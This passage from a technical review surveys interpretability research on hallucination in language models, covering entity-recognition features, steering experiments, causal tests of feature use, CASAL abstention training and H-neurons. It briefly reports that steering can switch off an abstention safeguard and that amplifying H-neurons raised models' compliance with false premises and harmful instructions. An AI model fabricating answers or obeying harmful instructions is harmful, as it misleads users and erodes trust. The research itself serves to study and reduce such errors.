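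The circuit can also fail without any editing. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and they suppressed the default refusal, so the model gave a plausible guess. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any editing, it also declined when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

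The circuit responds to whether the model recognises the name, not whether it knows the requested fact. If many hallucinations arise this way, the riskiest questions are about people and things famous enough for the model to recognise but not famous enough for it to have learned the requested detail.

However, the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and Anthropic didn't measure whether any of these edits lowers the rate of false answers over a larger set of questions. Some edits failed. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The edits that worked generally had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary values. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

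### Two latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They first tested what the model could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by having it complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

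They then recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token of each name. If $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which latent $j$ is active, and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones, the latent's separation score for unknown entities is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that fires on every unknown entity and on no known one scores 1. Some latents might work for films but not for cities, so Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each type of entity $t$ and chose the latent with the best worst case:

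$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}$$

Reversing the subtraction in the same procedure gave a known-entity latent. Both this latent and the unknown-entity latent lie in the middle layers. The unknown-entity latent activates on made-up names, such as "Michael Joordan" and a song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity latent activates on the real ones.

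Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model with the latents on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding each latent's vector at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The steering strength was 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model abstain on almost 100% of the questions. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered abstention only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player whom the model had declined to describe without steering. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

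They also ablated the unknown-entity direction by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along it. The model then abstained much less, which is some evidence that it relies on the direction. But the ablation removes the direction at every layer and token at once, so it doesn't show that the latent's value at the name is what matters.

Part of the effect seems to come from blocking recall. In later layers, certain attention heads carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities. An edit like this could suppress correct answers as well as false ones.

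The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their latents influenced abstention in the chat model. Chat training may have connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour, which would fit Anthropic's account. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball" instead of declining to answer.

### Whether the model uses the latents

Such a large edit takes the latents far outside their natural range, so Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined what the latents do within that range. They first repeated the published result on 400 new questions about unknown entities. Steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%, slightly below the original figure, mostly because they graded the answers more strictly. The latents still separated known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent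 and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent.

They then set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values. On ordinary questions, its score at the end of a name has a median of 4.8 and never exceeds 31.7, but the published steering raises it to about 118. On a fresh set of 400 questions, setting it to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, moved abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%.

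The fair comparison for this 1.5 points is 12.0 points, not the 46 from published steering, because the published edit also covers the tokens after the name, whereas the new one changes a single token. The push to 118 is about ten times as large as the push to 15.5 and had about eight times the effect, so the latent may have a weak effect that grows in proportion to the push, rather than one that appears only outside the natural range. The interval is too wide to tell. Either way, the latent's natural variation is too small to explain much of the model's abstention.

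The known-entity latent did no better in a test that used two names for the same thing. The game *Battlefield Play4Free*, for example, is also called BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, models answered questions 11.2 points more accurately when the prompt used the more common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The vector therefore contains the information that helps, but this latent doesn't carry it.

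### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li measured how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown names a feature carries. They matched each question about a known entity, $c_0$, with one of the same type about an unknown entity, $c_1$. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the feature's values on the two questions, and let $Y(c, z)$ be 1 if the model abstains on question $c$ with the feature set to $z$, and 0 otherwise. The natural contrast is how much more often the unedited model abstains on the unknown entities:

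$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]$$

Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one. If the feature is enough to produce abstention, the model should now abstain about as often as it does on unknown names. The score is the fraction of the contrast that this reproduces:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

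Removal copies the value the other way, from the known name into the question about the unknown one. If the model depends on the feature, it should stop abstaining:

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

Rescue needs two edits. The first, in an earlier layer, makes an unknown name look more like a known one, which lowers both the feature's value and the rate of abstention. The second restores the feature to its original value in a later layer while the first edit stays in place. If $Y_U$ is the outcome with the first edit alone and $Y_{U+R}$ the outcome with both,

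$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\right]}$$

A score of 1 means that restoring the feature brings back all the lost abstentions, so the first edit must have acted through that feature.

The unedited Gemma model abstained on 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of 148 about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's values produced 13 new abstentions but turned 8 abstentions into answers, a net gain of 5. This gives a score of 5/41, or 0.12. For the known-entity latent, the net gain was 2, which gives a score of 0.05.

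| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammatical number, 147 features (Pythia-70M) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

None of the four scores for the latents is clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs, the scores are imprecise, and the upper ends of their intervals range from 0.24 to 0.39. The data rule out either latent accounting for most of the contrast, but one of them could still account for a quarter of it.

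The tests can return high scores, as the last row of the table shows. It covers features, from earlier work on a very small model, that track whether a subject is singular or plural and so whether "is" or "are" should follow. All three of their scores are high. Che and Li also tested a direction for refusing on instruction in the same Gemma model. Setting it to a value typical of refusals raised refusal by 29 points, so the right edit at one token, within the natural range, can clearly change behaviour.

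The scores also depend on how a value is written into the model. For the grammar features, Che and Li tried a second method, which matched the requested values far more exactly. The model still gave the right verb on almost every pair, but the installation score fell to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56. Later layers read the whole residual stream, and the two methods leave it in different states. A low score is therefore evidence against one way of editing one feature, and another method could score differently.

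### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A single SAE latent may describe a signal poorly even when the signal is present, so Che and Li also built known–unknown directions by subtracting average activations, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. The middle rows of the table show that these directions carry much more of the contrast than the latents do, but in opposite ways in the two models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction's value raised abstentions on questions about known entities from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 abstentions for unknown entities. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient. Removing it from the questions about unknown entities only lowered abstentions from 299 to 287. Other components may carry the same signal and make up for the loss, but the earlier edit probably also changed something else that matters. If redundancy were the only explanation,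 restoring one copy of the signal should be enough, and the rescue score should be much higher than 0.26.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the direction eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, while installing it reproduced only 0.27. This would be expected if abstention needs several conditions at once, because the model would often answer without this signal, but the signal couldn't produce an abstention unless the other conditions were present. The rescue score of 0.09 suggests that the earlier edit acted mostly by other routes.

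The Llama direction looks more useful for reducing hallucination, because installing it at ordinary values makes the model abstain more. By the removal test, though, Llama hardly depends on it. Gemma depends more on its own direction, but turning it up would add few abstentions.

Both directions were edited at only one token, which may understate how much the models rely on them. For example, removing the refusal direction at a single layer and token lowered refusal by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points.

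### Good detectors that don't steer

A replication in a much larger model also found that detecting unfamiliar names is easier than using that signal to change the model's behaviour. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for entity-recognition latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.887, a difference within the margin of error. Steering with the single latent did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

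Ablating 200 latents at once, 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of ablating random latents. But when Vicentino had another model grade the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The comparison with random latents showed that these latents matter more than others, but it couldn't show that changing them reduces hallucination.

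The rise in fabrication is arguably to be expected if the model uses some of these latents to detect that it lacks an answer. The loss of every correct answer suggests that the ablation also damaged recall. Oddly, the unedited model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, so the effect may differ in size on questions that the model answers more accurately.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*: the direction that detects a made-up name differs from the one that produces a refusal. From layer 5 onwards in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Adding the difference between the two groups' average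 activations made the model refuse less often. Amplifying an SAE latent for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change refusals.

They also built two directions from the model's output vocabulary. The detection direction points towards cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction points towards words such as "cannot" and away from words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In three other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it was between 0.13 and 0.20.

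This number is weaker evidence than it seems. Galeone and colleagues chose both lists of words by hand, and different lists might give a different angle. They also found that the angle doesn't predict whether steering works. The same geometry appears in a Llama model that refused every question about an invented entity, so that model's refusals must depend on some other route from recognition to output. They could also perfectly steer whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, even though a detection direction built from activations was again nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled this behaviour.

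Galeone and colleagues' proposed repair rotates the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a separate set of questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one mistaken refusal among 55 questions about real things. These are good results for such a simple edit, but the rotation may not be responsible for them. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 degrees (no rotation) to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90% refusals, and they didn't test the unrotated direction on the harder questions.

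### The case for editing anyway

Editing part of a model can be useful even if the unedited model never relies on that part. The low scores in Che and Li's audit therefore don't count against steering that makes a model decline to answer when it would otherwise invent something, while leaving its correct answers unchanged.

The best evidence for this defence comes from *Where Confabulation Lives* by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025). They asked Llama 3 8B about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports, legal topics and medical conditions. The unedited model listed symptoms for one invented disorder, "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". To find a direction that separates real from invented entities, they took the activations just before the first word of the answer and compressed them to a few important coordinates. They then averaged the compressed activations for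 each group and mapped the difference between the two averages back into the model's original activation space.

The signal transferred well between most topics. A classifier trained only on questions about celebrities was at least 91% accurate in every other category, though one trained on the medical questions did little better than guessing elsewhere. The signal also seems to depend on more than the name. When Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on questions that need no facts about the entity, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, it was close to random on the original questions.

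Ardoin and colleagues then steered with the celebrity direction in all eight categories. The model fabricated less as the steering got stronger, and at moderate strengths it still answered most questions about real entities. At extreme strengths it began to deny knowledge of real things, and its text became less coherent. This leaves a useful range of strengths where false answers fall much faster than true ones, though they caution that practical use would need much more testing. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, describes a way to train the benefit of this kind of steering into the model's weights.

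Such steering needs to be selective. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the steering that stopped fabrication about unknown entities could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. An engineer could steer only when a probe classifies the name as unfamiliar, but with a probe that reliable, it would be simpler to replace the answer with "I don't know" instead of steering. Either policy would disadvantage some users. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) points out that abstaining on unfamiliar names means abstaining more on obscure people and places, including when the model could answer correctly. The paper also found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so someone with access to the activations could switch the safeguard off.

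The low scores may also come from looking for the circuit in too small a place. Anthropic's account involves whole groups of features, and a single latent could carry a small share of a signal that many components produce together. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found such a spread in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined a margin between the model's strongest tendency to answer and its strongest tendency to abstain, just before it writes the first word:

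$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

Here $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention. The model is expected to answer if $\Delta$ is positive, and this rule predicted its actual behaviour 97.6% of the time. Because every attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream, the margin $\Delta$ is approximately the sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component and trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards shut, and kept the components whose gates resisted.

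The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the outcome. On average, the margin still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Many of these questions are unanswerable because they have no definite answer or lack a document the model would need, not because they involve an unfamiliar name, so this may not be the circuit that Anthropic traced.

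Increasing abstention was difficult even with the wider circuit. Multiplying the output of the answer-favouring components by 10 nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but multiplying the output of the abstention-favouring ones by up to 1,000 barely reduced unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues had more success when they left the circuit unchanged and trained a small classifier to read it. The classifier's choices between answering and abstaining were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the model's own margin, with 2.5 times fewer mistaken abstentions.

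## Errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge

Editing a model's activations might help it state a fact it has stored, but if it never learned the fact, the best an edit can do is make it abstain. How much editing can achieve therefore depends on the share of errors due to each cause, and estimates of that share differ greatly.

### Two places where recall can fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the two causes inside the model. They started from an existing account of how a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is". While the model processes "Australia", MLPs in the lower layers add facts about the country to the residual stream. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the fact needed to complete the sentence and bring it to the last token,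 and an error can come from either step.

They ran about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts through three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they converted the MLP outputs at the subject into scores over the model's vocabulary and checked where the correct answer ranked. If it was in the top 1% in at least one layer, they attributed the error to selection. Otherwise they attributed it to missing information about the subject. Selection accounted for 78% of the errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J, the oldest of the three. Activation patching results were consistent with this classification, since lower MLPs contributed most to the errors from missing information and upper attention layers contributed most to the selection errors.

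This is a lenient test of whether a model has retrieved a fact. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, so "Canberra" would pass even if 300 other tokens scored higher. Some of the selection errors are therefore probably due to missing knowledge.

Yu and colleagues also proposed a repair that fine-tunes the model on the correct answers while training the MLPs to retrieve them and the attention heads to select them. On reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model kept 95.5% of its previously correct answers. But the training data contained the answers to those same questions, so the method partly teaches new facts, and the result doesn't show that an edit can make a model use facts it already stores.

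### Errors on questions the model can answer

A simpler way to test whether a model has a fact is to ask it several times. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each question from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They classed a question as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong, and excluded the few in between. For each model, about 66% of TriviaQA questions were known and about 30% were unknown.

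They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly counts a fact as reachable without new information or new weights if rewording the question produces the right answer.

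Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their categories. They applied a version of inference-time intervention to 48 attention heads, with a separate direction for each kind of error. The table gives the results for everyday prompts, such as requests for help. Its last column is for the direction fitted on errors despite knowledge.

| | Errors from missing knowledge corrected | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Right answers lost |
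|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 6.3% | 18.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 3.9% | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 5.4% | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 5.3% | 23.2% | 4.1% |

Steering corrected errors two to five times as often when the model had the fact, but most of those errors remained. The few corrections in the first column could be luck, or the model may have stored the fact but failed to produce it in six attempts. In a small trial with Llama, doubling the steering strength widened the gap, raising corrections from 13% to 29% for errors despite knowledge but only from 2.4% to 3.6% for errors from missing knowledge.

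Another reason to steer selectively is that steering can spoil more answers than it corrects. Across all the prompts and models, it spoiled at most 7% of the answers that were already right, but right answers greatly outnumber errors on questions the model knows. Out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama can answer, it gets about 52 wrong with everyday prompts. Steering corrects 8 of those and spoils about 29 of the other 948. The same calculation gives a net loss in every row of the table, although it ignores any answers that steering happens to correct on questions the model doesn't know.

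It is also unclear how much the direction matters. The model answered the known questions correctly six times out of six under another prompt, so almost any disturbance might restore some of the right answers. Yu and colleagues saw something like this when they added random noise to the subject of a sentence. For selection errors, more than half of the noise samples made the model prefer the true answer to its wrong one, compared with 14% for errors with missing information. Simhi and colleagues don't compare their vector with a random one, so part of its effect may come from the disturbance itself.

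### Errors made with confidence

Simhi and colleagues also sorted the errors despite knowledge by how certain the model was. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as confident.

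Users are least likely to catch confident errors, and so are methods that abstain when the model seems unsure. Confident errors also recur more often than chance would predict. Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 41% across prompt wordings, compared with 14% for equally sized random samples of its errors. Linear probes on the activations caught confident errors almost as well as other errors, and adding more confident errors to the training data improved detection by a few points.

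An edit that corrects errors one model makes despite knowing the answer may be of little use in another model. Among questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

### Stored facts that large models fail to recall

In the largest models, missing knowledge may cause fewer errors than failure to use stored knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model received the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's attempts were right. To count as known, it had to pass the same threshold on four questions asked without the article, with two wordings in each direction. The questions ran in both directions because a model may be able to say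 where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer). Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. The failures were concentrated in obscure facts and reversed questions. Models struggled to produce the answers to reversed questions, but they could recognise them in a multiple-choice list as well as they could recognise the answers to direct questions.

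These figures probably overstate how often a stored fact leads to a wrong answer in normal use. A fact counts as not recalled if the model fails any of the four questions, including the unusual reversed ones. The opening text of about 100 words may also help a model work out a fact it never memorised, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed.

The share of errors attributed to missing knowledge depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. About 90% of the TriviaQA errors in the *HACK* models came from missing knowledge under the six-answer test, compared with 22% of errors in the older Llama-2 under Yu and colleagues' vocabulary test. The questions also differed, but it seems unlikely that the newer models lack so much more knowledge.

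### What the truth signal depends on

If a model lacks a fact, it can't compare its answer with that fact, yet probes can still detect many such errors. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained probes to detect false answers in 12 models, then stopped the later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". For some answers, which they call question-anchored, the probe's prediction flipped, so it must have depended on information from the question. For the rest, which they call answer-anchored, the prediction stayed the same.

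Two further tests supported the division. Replacing the subject of the question changed the probe's verdict much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Removing the question, leaving only the model's answer as input, barely changed the probe's output for answer-anchored answers. In those cases the probe seems to detect something about the answer itself, perhaps how typical it is of a guess.

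Question-anchored answers were more often correct and were about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the question when they have the relevant knowledge and on patterns in the answer when they don't. Part of the link between anchoring and correctness could come from how anchoring is defined. If hiding the question makes a probe more likely to label any answer false, the labels that flip will mostly be on answers it had labeled true, and most of those are correct.

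The distinction is useful for detection either way. A second probe could predict which kind of answer the model had given, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. Luo and colleagues used this prediction to strengthen or weaken the attention from the answer to the question before the main probe read the activations. For Llama-3-8B, detection on Natural Questions rose from 0.70 to 0.79. But an answer-anchored signal is of little use for editing, because it can show that an answer looks like a guess but doesn't contain the right answer.

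Even with a stored fact, the confidence signal may not be independent of the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether the two come from the same components in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They then blanked out the subject of the question and restored the original activations at one location at a time. Let $m$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $p$ the probe's output. If both depend on the same components, restoring a location should recover the same fraction of each:

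$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{blanked}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{blanked}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}$$

This prediction usually explained over 60% of the variation in $m$. Removing whole attention or MLP layers gave a weaker match, with a median of 33%, but the match was still better than chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the components are largely but not entirely the same.

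Some overlap is inevitable because both the answer and the probe need information about the subject. The restoration test also left out questions where the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less, which excludes confident hallucinations. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some of those cases the probe follows the path that leads to the wrong answer. If so, a fault in recall would also corrupt the signal used to detect it.

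### Training a model to abstain

When a model lacks a fact, the remaining options are to look it up, for instance with a search, or to abstain. CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), a three-step method developed at Meta by Yang and colleagues, trains abstention into the model's weights, so the model needs no steering while it runs.

1. Sample ten answers to each training question. Label the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leave out the rest.
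2. Record the residual stream $a(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$, in one chosen layer. Subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones to get a steering vector, $v = \bar{a}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{a}_{\text{known}}$. Use it to set a target for each question, further along $v$ if the question is unknown and further back if it is known:

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is unknown} \\ a(x) - \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \end{cases}$$

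3. Train part of that layer so that its new output $a'(x)$ lands close to the target. The loss is the average squared distance for unknown questions plus the average for known ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\lVert t(x) - a'(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\lVert t(x) - a'(x)\rVert^2$$

The trained weights then replace the old ones. The rest of the model stays unchanged, and training uses the text of correct answers only to label the questions, which reduces the amount of training needed. With 640 examples, CASAL matched or beat three standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800.

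Yang and colleagues measured hallucination as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. The table shows this rate before and after training, on questions from a different source or group than the training data.

| Trained on → tested on | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia → web | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
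| PopQA, group 1 → group 2 | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| TriviaQA → EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

Refusals rose much more on unknown questions than on known ones, so the model didn't just become more reluctant to answer. But it did lose some correct answers. The refusal and accuracy rates on known questions add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures presumably cover only the questions the model answered. If so, the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80% on the TriviaQA web questions, from 75% to 68% on PopQA, and by one percentage point on EntityQA.

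The EntityQA result would be the best evidence that CASAL works on unfamiliar data, but its baseline is doubtful. The starting rates of 50.74% attempted and 95.82% accuracy are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions, and another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.59% accuracy on EntityQA. The final rate of 11.7% is low either way, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Performance on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and science hardly changed. Ordinary steering at run time reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but lost more correct answers. CASAL also reduced hallucination in a model that answers questions about images, from 72% to 33%, although refusals of known questions rose from 14% to 25%. Yang and colleagues tested only short answers and did not try reasoning models.

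It isn't clear why CASAL works when similar steering backfired in Gemma 2 2B. Galeone and colleagues attribute the Gemma failure to a mechanism that copies the name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the name is unfamiliar.

### How many of 100 errors each remedy could remove

Suppose a small open model and a frontier model each make 100 errors. The small model makes 90 from missing knowledge and 10 despite knowledge, roughly the split in the *HACK* models. The frontier model makes 10 from missing knowledge and 90 despite knowledge, roughly as Calderon and colleagues' results imply when the model can't think first. The lower two rows use typical rates from the experiments. Steering corrects 20% of errors despite knowledge and 5% of those from missing knowledge, while CASAL prevents 36% to 69% of errors from missing knowledge.

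| | Small open model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Most that releasing stored facts could correct | 10 | 90 |
| Most that abstaining on missing facts could remove | 90 | 10 |
| Corrected by steering at measured rates | 6 or 7 | 18 or 19 |
| Removed by CASAL at measured rates | 32 to 62 | 4 to 7 |

For the small model, abstention is clearly the better remedy, although it adds no correct answers. For the frontier model, CASAL might remove many more errors than the table shows, because it labels a question unknown whenever the model usually gets it wrong, even if the fact is stored. But this would train the model to abstain on questions that it could answer with more effort. At the rates that Calderon and colleagues measured, letting the model think before it answers would recover 36 to 58 of the 90 without editing its activations.

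## Neurons and sparse features that predict hallucination

A steering vector changes the input to thousands of neurons at once. If a few neurons caused most hallucination, an engineer could reduce their activity and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In December 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is false. Later work has confirmed that such small sets predict errors, but editing them has mostly failed to make models more accurate.

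### How to find an H-neuron

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model to each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated the answer, since a phrase such as "The answer is" is neither true nor false.

Next they measured each neuron's contribution with a ratio called CETT. For a neuron $j$ with activation $z_j$ and output vector $w_j$, it is the length of what the neuron adds to its MLP layer's output, relative to the length of the whole output:

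$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k w_k \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the answer words and, separately, over all the other words. A linear classifier then learned to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses. This stops it from choosing neurons that respond to any statement of fact or to ordinary grammar. It finds weights $\theta$ that minimise

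$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $x_i$ holds the contributions of all neurons in example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-neurons. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters they make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, which is about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

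On test sets where guessing would score 50%, the classifier for Gemma 3 27B correctly classified 83.6% of TriviaQA answers, 72.0% of answers to biomedical questions and 95.9% of answers about invented things. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons scored 65.2%, 61.8% and 58.2%. Results were similar in most of the other models, although the H-neuron classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43.1% on invented things, worse than guessing.

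### Compliance and factual error

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. They suspected that inventing an answer is one form of over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the same neurons should affect other forms too, so they measured how often the model accepted a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), followed a misleading document, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obeyed harmful instructions.

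Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four tests, though some curves dipped. The average increase per unit of $\alpha$ was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Suppression and amplification mostly moved compliance in opposite directions, so general disruption is a poor explanation for these changes, but the paper describes no matching edits to random neurons.

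The effects are modest, and none of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong. Lower compliance isn't always an improvement, since a model that ignores misleading documents may also be less faithful to accurate ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

They also argue that H-neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models detected false answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. In most models, instruction tuning changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of other neurons. So the signal exists before chat training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why pretraining produces errors. But the base-model test compared the classifiers with guessing, not with classifiers that use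 random neurons, so it doesn't show that H-neurons predict false answers better than other neurons do.

### The replication

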